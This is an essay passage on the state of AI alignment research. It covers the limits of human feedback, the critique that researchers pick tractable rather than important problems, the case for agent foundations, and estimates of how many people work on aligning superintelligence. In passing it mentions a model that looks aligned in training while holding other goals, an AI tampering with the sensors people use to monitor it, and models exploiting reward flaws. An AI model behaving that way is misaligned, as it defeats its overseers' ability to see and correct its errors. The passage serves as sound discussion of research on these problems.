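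According to this researcher, people who worked on human feedback widely acknowledged that it probably would not be enough for AI more capable than people. The companies' best plan was to take human feedback as far as possible, use AI systems to help with supervision, and eventually have them help with alignment research. The researcher found it embarrassing that nobody had anything better, but was still optimistic because people had put less effort into alignment than it took to build GPT-4, so their lack of progress was almost no evidence of how hard the problem was.

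Good behaviour from existing models does not resolve MIRI's main objection, that a model could behave well in training and still have other goals. Both MIRI's researchers and Christiano would expect many models to look aligned. Ngo reports that a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic told him the best way to follow the company's progress on alignment was to use Claude and see how aligned it was. This is a reasonable test of Claude, but it cannot distinguish between MIRI's and Christiano's views of what would happen with a much more capable system.

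Some defenders of present methods do not claim to have solved the problem. One mentioned several lines of work that could prevent a catastrophe, including reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but added that people might not be able to know in advance that such work had succeeded.

### Searching where the light is good

The theorist who imagined the chief executive thought that most alignment researchers chose problems they could make progress on, whether or not those problems mattered.

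This could happen even if nobody was careless. Suppose two graduates, Alice and Bob, enter the field. Alice studies how to get an AI to report what it knows, realises after a few months that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate and gets some small results, so he continues and funders support him. After many such decisions, the field contains far more people like Bob. The theorist admitted that, on this account, the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on.

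The theorist also thought people flinch from hard problems. For example, an AI might tamper with the cameras and other sensors people use to monitor it. People could then neither notice its mistakes nor train it to stop making them. A researcher who sees no way to begin on this problem may return to something easier and justify the choice later. The theorist's remedy was to recruit people with about as much technical knowledge as a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and to keep them mostly separate from the existing field.

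Other researchers objected on several grounds.

- It is hard to recognise progress at the time. When GPT-2 wrote a story about unicorns, nobody could be sure whether this was a step towards AGI or an amusing distraction. Some present alignment research may be in the same position.
- Theorists do not agree about which problems are the hard ones. Many of them must therefore be wrong, and they can waste years by refusing to give up. One researcher pointed to the leading alignment researchers of 2018, many of whose agendas had made little progress since.
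- Developers may not have time to adopt a different kind of AI. If AGI is only a few years away, research on existing systems is the only research they are likely to use.
- The keys might be under the light, and a search in the dark might never find them.

The theorist conceded part of the first point, replying that interpretability did not belong with the rest of prosaic alignment and might plausibly solve the core problems given about ten times as much time as there seemed to be. This is a large exception, because interpretability accounts for about a fifth of the people in McAleese's table.

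### Ngo's case for theory

Ngo prefers agent foundations for a different reason. Researchers want their work to apply to superintelligent systems they have never been able to test, and he thinks scientific theories are the best example of ideas that apply far beyond the cases already observed. Engineering improvements to existing models usually do not apply that broadly, so their main effects may be unforeseen, such as faster progress in AI. He considers agent foundations the only part of the field that consistently aims for the right kind of theory, though some interpretability research might also lead to it.

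One reader doubted that intelligence has simple laws like those of physics. If it doesn't, any theory neat enough to write down would have to assume away most of what matters. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. Until someone finds a good theory, it is hard to tell whether a subject is messy or just not yet understood.

Another reader raised the harder problem that if agent foundations produced a deep understanding of intelligence, developers could use it to build more powerful AI. Ngo criticises pragmatic researchers for helping developers do just that. He accepted that he had not yet resolved this problem, although he had some intuitions about why theory would help alignment more than capabilities. He also acknowledged an obvious interest in the question, since he now works on agent foundations, though he had been fairly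 dismissive of that work for his first five years in AI safety.

Ngo's argument is compatible with a correct forecast. Developers might reach AGI without a theory of intelligence and still need one to align it.

### How many people work on aligning superintelligence

Nguyen and Barnett wrote their post after talking to someone who assumed much of the AI safety community worked directly on aligning superintelligence. They could name only ARC, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered individuals, and probably Sequent, a newly announced group. They thought most others in the community worked on subjects such as evaluations, control, policy or demonstrations of misbehaviour, which might help only indirectly. They did not call this a mistake, and neither of them worked on alignment. They later decided their original title, which said almost nobody was working on alignment, was unnecessarily provocative.

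In a reply, a commenter who was probably also Christiano called the post a significant overstatement and estimated that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work, including those studying supervision, honesty, interpretability, and why models exploit flaws in their rewards. The commenter agreed that most of them were making incremental improvements, and saw "a real chance" that such methods would break down once AI began improving very quickly, or would never work particularly well. But the commenter thought it would be a huge mistake to conclude that the incremental work did not help.

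Others asked why ARC's speculative research on the workings of neural networks should count when research that builds on current interpretability did not. One commenter, who wasn't sure they agreed with the rule, suggested that methods that work on existing models may tell people little about superintelligence, and that researchers who want quick results will choose methods that depend on the model being weak. Another commenter noted that the post might be about methods that work at every level of ability, or only about the first superintelligent systems. This commenter thought the first systems might be much easier to align, and that aligning them might be enough if those systems then had time to work out how to align their successors.

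These definitions produce very different shares. If Nguyen and Barnett's list comes to 30 people (an invented figure), it is 5% of McAleese's 604. If "a few hundred" means 200 to 400, the share is 33% to 66%. Neither figure measures prosaic alignment exactly, because some people on the shorter list work on agent foundations and the larger group includes people who only want to understand existing models.

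Headcounts from the researcher who wrote soon after GPT-4 give another estimate of the share. By this account, OpenAI had about 7 people on alignment methods meant to scale to more capable systems, DeepMind had 10 to 20, and Anthropic had 20 to 30 on alignment and interpretability together. That comes to 37 to 57 people, or 12 to 19% of a field of 300. This estimate is probably too low because it leaves out everyone doing similar work elsewhere. Still, it gives no sign that prosaic alignment in the strict sense had grown beyond the roughly 30% of the field it may have had in 2018, even though language models were by then widely used.

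### Why a correct forecast says little about who believed it

The success of deep learning is some evidence about whether the forecast behind prosaic alignment was right, but not about how many people shared it. To find out whether prosaic alignment was marginal in 2018, we need evidence of what people were doing in 2018.

Whether safety researchers worked on machine learning before GPT-3 is a separate question from whether they expected language models to become so capable. A researcher who had spent 2018 training agents in gridworlds could have been just as surprised by GPT-3 as one who had never worked on machine learning. Because GPT-3 surprised so many people, it is easy to confuse the two questions and conclude that safety researchers were mathematicians who ignored machine learning.

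A large field can prepare for the wrong kind of AI as easily as a small one. Most safety researchers in 2018 worked outside MIRI, yet few of their experiments used language. Their expectations about AI were not independent, because they had all seen AlphaGo win and used many of the same algorithms and test environments.

Filan made this point in *Big Picture AI Safety*. He recalled that many people had recently thought the first generally intelligent system would look like AlphaGo, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. Now they expected it to look like a language model, and he wondered whether they were making the same mistake. He was inclined to think that AGI would differ from language models about as much as language models differ from AlphaGo. If he is right, the 600 people in McAleese's count have repeated the earlier bet, and there are twelve times as many of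 them as there were researchers who made it the first time.

The earlier bet on RL agents may also have been better than it looked in 2020. Since then, developers have trained language models with RL on a wide variety of problems and given them tools to act with, which makes the older research relevant again.
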